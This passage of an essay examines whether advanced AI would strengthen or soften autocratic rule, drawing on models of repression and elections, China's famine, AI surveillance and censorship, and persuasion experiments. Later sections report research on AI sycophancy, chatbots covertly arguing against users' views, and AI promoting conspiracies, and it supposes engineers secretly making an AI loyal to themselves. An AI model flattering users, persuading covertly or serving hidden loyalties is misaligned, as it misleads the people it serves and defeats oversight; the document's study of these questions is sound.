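The ruler is either popular or unpopular, but neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see the same public signs, such as opinion polls. If he is popular, the signs are always good. If he is unpopular, they may still be good because people are afraid, and this is more likely in a more repressive regime. The ruler then decides whether to mobilize his security forces. Mobilizing guarantees his survival but uses resources, though fewer in a more repressive regime because the forces are already in place. If he does not mobilize, the opposition may challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular.

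When the signs are bad, the ruler knows that he is unpopular and mobilizes. When they are good, the chance that he really is popular is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

where p is the chance before anyone saw the signs and q is the chance that an unpopular ruler gets good signs. The table uses invented numbers. It sets p at 40% and assumes that the opposition will challenge a ruler who has not mobilized if it sees more than a 30% chance that he is unpopular. A payoff of 1 means keeping power at no cost, and 0 means losing it.

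| | Light repression | Moderate repression | Heavy repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unpopular ruler gets good signs | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that a ruler with good signs is popular | 77% | 53% | 43% |
| Payoff from mobilizing | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| What he does after good signs, without elections | Nothing, and nobody challenges him | Gambles that he is popular | Mobilizes |
| Average payoff without elections | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
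| Average payoff with elections | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Under light repression, the opposition believes the good signs and stays at home. Under moderate or heavy repression it does not believe them, and the ruler must either pay to mobilize when there may be no threat, or save the money and risk being overthrown, as Ceauşescu was. In the moderate case he does better not to mobilize, although he then has a 47% chance of losing power.

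A partly competitive election can help a ruler because it gives the opposition new information. He decides how much to rig it, for example by choosing which candidates may run and where observers may go. If he rigged it completely, the opposition would learn nothing from his win. His best plan is to guarantee that he wins when he is popular and to rig the vote just enough to win some of the time when he is not.

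In the moderate case, an unpopular ruler should win 48% of the time. The opposition then sees a 70% chance that a winner is popular, just enough to deter a challenge. After good signs, the ruler's chance of surviving rises from 53% to 75%. The other 25% of the time, the election exposes his unpopularity and he falls. Gehlbach and colleagues mention Pinochet and Poland's Wojciech Jaruzelski as rulers who had to step down after losing votes they had organised.

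Elections can also change how much repression a ruler wants. If his state is capable of only light or moderate repression, the ruler in the table chooses light repression without elections, because it gives him 0.62 and moderate repression gives him 0.50. With elections, he chooses moderate repression and gets 0.67. If his state is also capable of heavy repression, he chooses heavy repression without elections and moderate repression with them. Managing information through elections therefore makes him more repressive in the first case and less in the second. Gitmez and Sonin's *The Dictator's Dilemma* instead predicts that propaganda and repression reinforce each other, because harsher punishment makes propaganda more persuasive.

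### False harvest reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. In *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) find that local officials competed to exaggerate their grain yields because Mao wanted to believe the campaign was working. As a result, the central government did not recognise the famine that followed or organise systematic relief until two years after it began.

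China's Great Famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961, more than any other famine in history, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). Even after the government had taken its share of the harvest, the countryside as a whole had almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass starvation, but people starved in some areas while other areas had enough.

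Meng and colleagues attribute much of this to the way the government collected grain. It fixed each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose it plans to leave every region 200 kilograms per person. It expects a fertile region to grow 400 and a poor region to grow 250, so it sets quotas of 200 and 50. Both harvests then fall by a fifth. The fertile region grows 320 and keeps 120, while the poor one grows 200 and keeps 150. More people die where the land is better, a pattern that Meng and colleagues find in the famine years. They estimate that the quota system explains 32% to 43% of the deaths.

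False reports were therefore only part of the cause of the famine. China's leaders blamed local officials for exaggerating, but the leaders had an obvious motive to shift the blame. Honest reports would also have saved few people if nobody could change the quotas in time. A superintelligence could have measured every harvest and recalculated every quota within a day.

### What an accurate and loyal AI would change

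Today's AI systems can only imperfectly work out what people really think from what they buy, read and say at home. If an AI could do this well, the ruler in Kuran's model would learn how many people hate him and who might set off a wave of protest. In the example of 100 citizens, he could prevent the uprising by stopping the one person willing to protest alone. Citizens would still know no more about each other than before. Neither the shah nor Khomeini had this information, but a ruler with such an AI would have it while his opponents would not.

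If the deputy in the disloyal-deputy model were an intent-aligned AI, it would have no use for a bribe, so the ruler could have the best possible advice without fearing betrayal. He could also jail his critics without ending up with incompetent advisers, which would break the cycle that Egorov and Sonin describe. He would still have to trust the engineers who build the AI, since they could secretly make it loyal to themselves. Gehlbach has previewed a newer model in which a ruler's closest aide can try to replace him, and these engineers would be in a good position to do that. Once the AI was working and loyal to the ruler, it could monitor the engineers too.

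The election model needs a larger change. *Calibrating the dictator's dilemma*, a 2026 replication by an AI system, points out that a single number for repressiveness determines both how easily the ruler can mobilize and how little the ruler can learn from public signs. An AI would separate these two effects, because a ruler who had one could frighten everyone and still know what they thought.

In the numerical example, a ruler who learns privately from an AI whether he is popular does not need to mobilize when he is popular. Under heavy repression, this raises his average payoff from 0.65 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.79. He might sometimes bluff by not mobilizing when he is unpopular, but this would gain him nothing on average. He gets 0.64 under moderate repression and still gets 0.62 under light repression. Heavy repression is now clearly his best choice, and would remain so if he could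 also hold elections.

This result depends on mobilizing being difficult in a mild regime. If machines could put down any revolt with almost no effort, the ruler's payoff would be nearly 1 at every level of repression. Gehlbach and colleagues assume that a ruler who is equally well off at every level picks the lowest. Under that assumption, a fully secure ruler would be mild, as the hopeful argument from security predicts. But the model gives him no reason to prefer mildness, and a ruler who enjoyed his subjects' fear could choose differently.

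### Fewer disasters, better services and better-aimed repression

Accurate information would prevent disasters that the ruler does not want. Egorov and Sonin blame the Chinese famine, and the Soviet famine of the early 1930s, on gross mismanagement combined with the dictators' disregard for human life. An AI would correct the mismanagement, but not necessarily the disregard. In the late 1950s China exported about 2% of its grain, partly in exchange for industrial equipment. A leader who cared more about the equipment than the peasants could have kept exporting even knowing exactly how many would die.

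The AI in these models makes rulers better at getting what they want, but it doesn't make them care more about whether other people's lives go well. How much citizens gain from it therefore depends on what their ruler already wants.

Public services would probably improve under most rulers. An AI could find clinics that have run out of medicine and officials who are stealing from them. Even a ruler who cared only slightly about his citizens or his popularity would have reason to fix both problems. Many of today's autocrats would probably like to run better hospitals but cannot find out what is wrong with the ones they have.

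With an AI, repression would improve in the same way, because the ruler would more often arrest the people capable of organising resistance. If the AI reported that dockworkers in one port were furious about their pay and named the three people most likely to lead a strike, the ruler could raise the dockworkers' pay, arrest the three, or do both. *Authoritarian Elections* similarly argues that votes show a dictator how popular he is, which helps him direct favours and shares of power more precisely.

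### Freedoms that rulers allow for the sake of information

Some autocrats allow limited freedoms partly because they need to know what is going on. China has let villagers elect local committees and petition higher officials about abuses by lower ones. King, Pan and Roberts, cited by Egorov and Sonin, found that Chinese censors allowed criticism of the government but removed posts that could help people organise.

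Egorov and Sonin also describe earlier work with Sergei Guriev on why some dictators allow a freer press. A dictator without much oil needs his officials to govern well, and independent newspapers help him see whether they do. A dictator with plenty of oil can manage without that information. The data fit this explanation, since dictatorships with more oil have less press freedom, while oil makes no such difference in democracies. A ruler with a superintelligence could silence the press and still learn how well his officials govern.

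Secret police have been the main alternative to a free press, but a ruler who relies on them has to share money and power with them. AI surveillance would remove that need too. A journalist who exposed a corrupt mayor would then be telling the ruler something he already knew, while also informing the public. Petitions and village elections would likewise give him no new information.

A ruler could still use elections to convince the opposition that he is popular, as in Gehlbach and colleagues' model, because a private report from his AI would not do so. But he needs to convince the opposition only if it might otherwise overthrow him.

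A secure ruler might still keep these freedoms. Even if he no longer needed a newspaper, he would not have to fear it, and closing it might annoy people whose good opinion he wanted. But it would survive only as long as he tolerated it, whereas an editor today can sometimes count on the ruler's need for honest news.

### Rulers who do not want to know

In all these models the ruler wants the truth and has trouble getting it. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that their survey leaves out emotions, religion, culture and psychology. Mao's behaviour in 1959 is an obvious example of what the survey omits. That summer his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a letter criticising the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against officials who shared Peng's doubts, and the death rate peaked the following spring.

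An AI could keep reporting bad harvests when a frightened minister would stop. But a ruler like Mao, who dismissed Peng, could also have the AI retrained to be more agreeable or order it to stop mentioning the harvest. Intent alignment does not rule this out. An AI that tried to do what Mao wanted would have to decide whether he wanted accurate figures or to hear that his campaign was succeeding.

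Security from overthrow could make this problem worse. Ceauşescu's false beliefs about his popularity led to his death, and fear of the same fate gives other dictators a reason to listen to bad news. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow could ignore bad news for decades while his citizens suffered the consequences.

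## How autocracies have used AI so far

Autocrats already use AI to find out what their citizens are planning. These rulers still have enemies to fear, and their systems are much weaker than a superintelligence, but their purchases show what they wanted from the technology. Economists have measured some of the results in China.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed evidence comes from the years before chatbots. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with about three million government contracts and the records of 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition AI.

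When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, its police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

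It is harder to tell whether the AI prevented protests, because police bought most of it where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which officials can't control. In an average prefecture, a one-unit rise in their measure of protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 units. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by 0.69 units, about a quarter less. The standard error of that reduction is 0.12, so the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The effect of the weather fell by about half where police had more cameras as well as more AI, but cameras alone made no difference.

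Some of the apparent fall in unrest could reflect reduced news coverage, if the officials who bought AI also suppressed reports of protests. Beraja and colleagues reply that China has not generally censored news of local unrest, and that their results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

The firms benefited too. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products (49%) than it otherwise would have. Many of these were for shops and other commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. The contracts brought in money and may have given firms access to large amounts of data. For example, one police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could recognise at least 30 million people.

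This is evidence against the older expectation that repression holds back advanced industries. But Beraja and colleagues warn that AI is not the main reason for China's political stability. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, points out that Chinese people still protest about land seizures, unpaid wages and pollution.

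Officials bought AI after unrest, which fits the view that rulers repress people out of fear. But Beraja and colleagues did not test whether officials repressed people less once the AI had made them safer. The change in police hiring is more worrying, because patrol officers can refuse to break up a crowd and these departments were starting to need fewer of them.

Other autocracies and weak democracies import more Chinese surveillance AI in years when they have more unrest. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study which found that 11 African governments had spent over $2 billion on AI surveillance. This spending shows only that they expected the systems to work. Such systems fell well short in Iran, where the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women went on breaking it. When millions of people protested across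 all 31 provinces in January 2026, the regime still depended on men who were willing to shoot. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian's *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), it survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

### The digital dictator's dilemma

Censors have also adopted AI. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, explains that AI scans posts first and human reviewers then decide the unclear cases. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a man who joked about Xi and immortality in a message to a colleague on WeChat, China's main messaging app, but the colleague never received it.

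Censorship still needs people partly because AI becomes worse at spotting dissent as a government becomes more repressive. The political scientist Eddie Yang called this the "digital dictator's dilemma", extending to AI the older dilemma that repression makes people hide their views. An AI censor learns to recognise forbidden opinions from examples, which are scarce in a repressive country because people avoid writing such things and censors delete much of what they do write.

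Yang tested how repression affects AI's accuracy, using 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. He scored the posts' political sensitivity with a model from a real Chinese social media company, according to Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that the AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. In a crisis, people suddenly say what they had been hiding, in words the AI has seldom seen, just when the government most wants to silence them.

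Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, because they had the same gaps. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China does not censor, made the AI significantly more accurate. Law thinks such foreign data can fill only part of the gap, since people inside China use puns and code words that rarely appear elsewhere.

The experiment shows that repression can damage a censor's tools, but not that the damage threatens a regime. A reader of Farrell's article commented that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without needing especially good data on what people think.

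Newer systems may also have narrowed the gap. Developers train a language model on text from all over the world, including a great deal of dissent, before anyone trains it as a censor. AI News describes a leaked collection of 133,000 examples for training such a censor. The model's instructions are to look for complaints about corruption, labour disputes and rural poverty, and for historical analogies and idioms used as veiled criticism. The leak does not show how often the system caught such content.

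### The calibration dilemma

Governments also use AI to pick out people who might cause trouble. The AI gives each person a risk score, and the government decides how high a score must be for the police to act. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this creates an "autocrat's calibration dilemma", in which a low threshold means harassing many innocent people and a high one means missing real opponents.

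False flags are a severe problem because real opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of one million are planning to resist the government. An AI that is 99% accurate correctly flags 990 of them, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 people, which is 9,990. Only 9% of the 10,980 people flagged are opponents.

Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. In this table, the middle row is the 99% case, and the error rates in the other two are invented:

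| Threshold | Opponents flagged | Opponents missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 999 | 1 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian predict that governments will swing between the two errors, tightening control until people become angry and then suddenly loosening it. Their main example is China's pandemic health code, an app that gave each person a green, yellow or red code. A red code could confine someone to home. Some people got red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. After the protests of November 2022, the government abruptly dropped most of its controls.

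The example only partly supports their argument. People were angry about the lockdowns themselves, which also confined millions of people whom no algorithm had misclassified. Jennifer Pan, who studies Chinese censorship at Stanford, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that the backlash came because the controls disrupted daily life for so much of the population. She does not expect a similar backlash if mistakes affect only a few people. She also finds that Chinese officials will accept a great many false alarms to avoid missing one real threat. Choosing a threshold may therefore not be much of a dilemma for them.

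### Which limits stronger AI would remove

A more accurate AI would flag fewer innocent people for each real opponent, though Anastasopoulos and Lian believe that better AI cannot solve the problem, writing that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". The arithmetic depends on the error rate as well as on how rare opponents are. At 99.99% accuracy, the AI in the example would flag nearly all 1,000 opponents and only about 100 innocent people. If the city had ten opponents, the same AI would still flag about ten innocent people for each real one, so rarer threats require greater accuracy.

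A second check can help as much as a better first one. If the AI investigates the 10,980 people on the list, also with 99% accuracy, about 980 opponents and 100 innocent people remain. This works only if the second check uses new evidence, because an AI looking at the same data again would probably repeat its mistakes. Police today could not investigate 10,980 people closely, but a superintelligence could listen to every conversation those people had.

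Anastasopoulos and Lian are also pessimistic about what better AI can do for autocrats, because citizens adapt. They invent slang, wear masks or leave their phones at home, and an AI trained on their past behaviour falls behind. This gives people an advantage only while they can change faster than the AI can learn. A much stronger system could work out new slang from context within minutes and treat a phone left at home as a warning sign.

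The other reason is that officials distort the data, as they did with grain yields in the Great Leap Forward. A ruler whose AI watched the streets directly would not need their reports, but officials could still distort the data as long as they ran the sensors or chose what to record.

Yang's dilemma would be harder to remove completely. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), he argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve it. That is convincing for an AI that learns from public posts. Direct surveillance would add private conversations, purchases and facial expressions, which are more revealing. But people who knew that an AI was listening at home might censor themselves there too, and the AI could learn little from someone who had never dared to discuss politics. A superintelligence might still guess that person's views from how similar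 people behaved elsewhere.

No improvement in AI would let a ruler predict with certainty who will protest, because people often do not know in advance whether they would join. But he would not need to predict this if his machines could disperse a march in minutes. He would still make mistakes, but the calibration dilemma would no longer constrain him, because those mistakes would not endanger him. If he relied on early arrests anyway, innocent people would suffer from his errors and be unable to hold him accountable.

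Greater accuracy could also strengthen surveillance in the meantime by making it harder to escape. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who has written a book on Chinese censorship, suggests in Truex's interview that fewer mistakes would mean less backlash too. Errors have sometimes turned people against the whole system, as they did with the health codes.

### AI in public services

Autocracies also use AI for ordinary government work, such as managing traffic, monitoring pollution and fighting crime. Beraja and colleagues counted 6,557 contracts between facial-recognition firms and Chinese public bodies other than security agencies, including hospitals, schools and state banks. The estimated reduction in unrest from these purchases was about a fifth of that from security agencies' purchases, and was too small to distinguish from zero.

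That result makes it less likely that AI reduced protest by improving local government in general. It is little evidence of whether the purchases helped patients or pupils, because Beraja and colleagues measured unrest and not the quality of services. They also did not measure whether people became freer.

Surveillance can be a popular service. Roberts notes that many Chinese people support facial recognition because they believe it reduces crime. Safer streets let people move about with less fear of others, which is a real benefit. But the same cameras can identify protesters, and citizens who welcome the technology have no say in how the police use it.

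China's health code app, whose stated purpose was to stop Covid-19, shows how quickly a service can become a means of control. In 2022, when rural banks in Henan province froze people's savings, depositors planned to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them. The app already restricted travel for people with red codes, so the officials did not need to build anything new.

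AI could also help citizens hold officials to account. Roberts suggests that people could use it to search millions of government documents for signs of corruption and take the evidence to court. This work once required an organisation, and China has closed most of the independent groups that might have done it. Her suggestion is speculative and depends on courts being willing to hear the case. A ruler who wanted honest local officials might welcome such searches, but he could stop them if they implicated his own family.

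### Political restrictions in Chinese chatbots

Citizens who ask a Chinese chatbot about corruption may not get an answer. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion.

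Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each question 100 times. They tested some models in 2023 and others in 2025. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer far more often:

| Model | Origin | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
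| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama models | United States | 0% to 3% |

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

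Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of the rules from other causes. If Chinese models were just less capable, they should also have done badly on less sensitive topics, but they refused much less often on those. If the cause were censored Chinese text in their training data, switching to English should have made a large difference, but it made a fairly small one. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect, but it also came from a university, which may be the real reason it refused less. Pan and Xu say their study cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals, but regulation is the most plausible explanation for a large part of the gap.

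Censorship also reaches models outside China through their training data. A study in *Nature* searched training data for Chinese state-coordinated material and, according to UC San Diego, found it in 23% of documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or institutions. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the wording. Fortune (2026) reports that there is no evidence Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models.

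Models built outside China also show political slant. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. They found that the models' judgements varied with the region where they were built and the language of the question. Judgements also differed among American models, and between Chinese models aimed at domestic users and those aimed at users abroad.

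A ruler would not have to accept the restrictions he imposes on the public's AI, and some are easy to remove. When Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a trip to the Great Wall, the conversation turned to Mao Zedong and the app deleted the entire chat, including the ticket information. This kind of filter sits outside the model, so engineers could leave it out of a private version. They could also retrain a model to stop refusing questions.

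Gaps and distortions in a model's training are harder to correct. An AI adviser trained mostly on official accounts of the Great Leap Forward might not warn a ruler that he was repeating Mao's mistakes. A superintelligence could probably detect such distortions by comparing Chinese sources with foreign ones, if its engineers gave it both. But they might be afraid to include harsh criticism of the ruler they worked for, and he might never discover what they had left out.

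## Experiments on whether AI advice could change a ruler's mind

Even an AI adviser trained on honest history may change only a ruler's methods. If it warned him that a farm policy would cause a famine, he could fix the policy and go on ruling as before. People who hope superintelligence would make autocrats kinder expect it to also change what a ruler wants. Researchers have run many experiments on whether talking to AI changes people's opinions, and a few on whether it changes their moral views.

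### Five steps from advice to action

For advice to make a ruler share power or free his critics, five things have to happen:

- He asks about his aims, and not only about how to achieve them.
- The adviser is free to disagree with him.
- Its argument persuades him.
- The change of mind lasts.
- He acts on it, even at a cost to himself.

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier ones have, and the last row is their product.

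| Step | Sceptical | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about his aims | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Lets the adviser disagree | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Finds the argument persuasive | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Stays persuaded | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Acts | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| All five | 0.04% | 1.5% | 25% |

Even someone who thinks every step is likely should therefore expect most rulers to fail at one of them.

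Multiplying the chances of each step can also understate the overall chance, because the steps are not independent. A ruler who wonders whether his aims are right is probably also more willing than most to hear disagreement and act on it. Suppose 20% of rulers are open-minded and have a 90% chance of taking each step, while the rest have a 20% chance. The average chance per step is 34%, which would give a 0.5% chance of taking all five steps if they were independent. But 59% of the open-minded rulers would take all five, so the chance across all rulers is about 12%. Nearly all of that comes from the open-minded group, whose size experiments on persuasion cannot measure.

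### How well AI persuades people

The evidence is strongest for the third step. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in text chats about British policy. Volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

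The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers had it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

*Just the Facts* (2026) also found that evidence mattered, in conversations about conspiracy theories. An AI that supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade reduced belief by about 12 points, about as much as an AI that was told to persuade. The AI was clearly less effective only when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

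Information could change a ruler's conduct when that conduct rests on a mistake. If he jails critics because he wrongly thinks they are plotting to kill him, an adviser could show him that they are not. Information would be less likely to change the conduct of a ruler who understands his critics and jails them to stay in power.

AI can also persuade people of things that are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, depending on its instructions. Telling it to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A persuasive AI adviser could therefore make a ruler more or less paranoid, depending heavily on who had instructed it.

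### When nobody asks to be persuaded

In most of these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation in which the AI argued for something. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that people had not agreed to. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

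Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate AI's political influence, because a chatbot's users don't have to sit through its arguments. This applies especially to rulers, who can end a conversation more easily than anyone.

This makes the first step more important. If a ruler only asks his AI about budgets and troop movements, occasional remarks about the value of free speech may have almost no effect. He might hear more of them than the participants did, since he would discuss politics all day, but he would also be more likely to notice them.

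Studies have had mixed results on whether AI persuades people less when they know it is trying to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, warning participants beforehand did not detectably reduce persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosure reduced persuasion on British policy questions. One of its disclosures showed people the chatbot's instructions word for word, which may be harder to ignore than a general warning. A ruler could also demand to see the instructions, and he has more reason than most people to distrust whoever wrote them.

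In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), a LessWrong post, Karthik Tadepalli argues that the persuasion measured in studies has not carried over to the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Covert influence is hard to observe, so the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the result of the eight-week experiment.

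### How long a change of mind lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their volunteers again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen by about six-sevenths, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen by an even larger share, from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Some conversations can make people less sure of their views without giving them new ones. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that talking to AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but an AI instructed to strengthen those beliefs did not do so. A ruler who became less certain that he was right might punish dissenters less harshly, or he might put off decisions.

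Fading would matter less to a ruler who talked to his adviser every day, because the adviser could repeat the argument. He would also have a long time to change his mind. If the 1.5% chance in the middle column applied independently each year, he would have a 53% chance of taking all five steps at some point in 50 years. The actual chance would be lower, because a man who has refused to discuss his aims for ten years will probably refuse in the eleventh.

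A short-lived change of mind could be enough if the ruler did something hard to undo while it lasted. He might order the AI to obey an elected parliament from then on. If he regretted this a month later, the AI would no longer take his orders. But a passing mood could also lead him to entrench himself, by ordering the AI never to accept a successor from outside his family.

### Experiments on moral views

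Moral views may be harder to change than opinions about a tax or a conspiracy theory. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from deontology, which holds that some moral rules bind us even when breaking them would do more good. The other argued from utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much well-being they produce overall.

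Each group moved towards its chatbot's theory. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in how deontological they were and by about 1.0 in how utilitarian they were. Two weeks later, the differences were about 0.5 and 0.7. The participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered what they concluded with the chatbot's help.

These effects are large, but a ruler could change in the same way without becoming kinder. A more utilitarian ruler might decide that public order justified jailing a few hundred dissidents, and a more deontological one might decide that he had a duty to keep his dynasty on the throne. Neither theory, stated so briefly, settles whether a ruler's people have a right to remove him.

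Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to make people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient. Their 53 participants, averaging 23 years old, rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view of acts they had rated low and a more lenient view of acts they had rated high. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness, and was 4.7 two weeks later. It fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when the chatbot argued for leniency, and was 7.0 two weeks later. The participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation.

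Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer a second time, which would look the same as persuasion here. Teng and colleagues report ruling this out, but their sample is small, and the analysis of stricter judgments included only 26 people.

The chatbot had much less effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Its instructions did not include discussing punishment, so this result may be weak evidence of what it could have done. Still, a ruler harms his critics mainly by punishing them, and he could come to see dissent as less serious without reducing the punishment for it.

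In both studies, the researchers chose which views the AI should steer people toward. Neither study tested whether free reflection leads to good values, which is a largely philosophical question.

### From a changed opinion to a costly act

AI can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, people who had talked to the AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had discussed something neutral.

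However, the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In one experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation style. Supplying information about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions, but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, while its effect on behaviour was mostly among existing supporters.

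If rulers are similar, an AI adviser could have the most effect on one who is already half-willing to reform. For example, it might have persuaded Juan Carlos to move faster. It could also convince a determined autocrat that elections are fairer, but he might still do nothing about it.

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. In the comparison with human persuaders, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. A ruler who gives up power risks losing far more than a pound, since he may be prosecuted, as Chun and Roh were when a South Korean court sent them to prison.

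### How often AI flatters its users

An AI adviser might never give a ruler the argument that would change his mind. Today's AI models tend to agree with their users and praise them more than the evidence warrants, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models' responses contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases.

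In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either flattered them or did not. On seven-point scales, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A ruler who described his quarrel with a jailed journalist to such an AI might become more certain that she deserved to be jailed.

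Newer models vary widely in how readily they change their answers under pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 11 models to judge 240 short moral stories, then had a user challenge each verdict. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini's chance of changing its verdict rose by 38 percentage points, while Claude Opus 5's did not change. When the user mildly questioned the verdict without giving an opinion, GPT-5 mini's chance rose by only 5 points, less than that of some other models. A test that used only one kind of pushback would therefore have ranked the models misleadingly.

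Models also gave in more often on stories that were difficult for them, where the effect was about 40 points larger than on stories for which a model always gave the same answer. An adviser that firmly opposed a massacre might still give in when a ruler wanted to postpone an election by a year.

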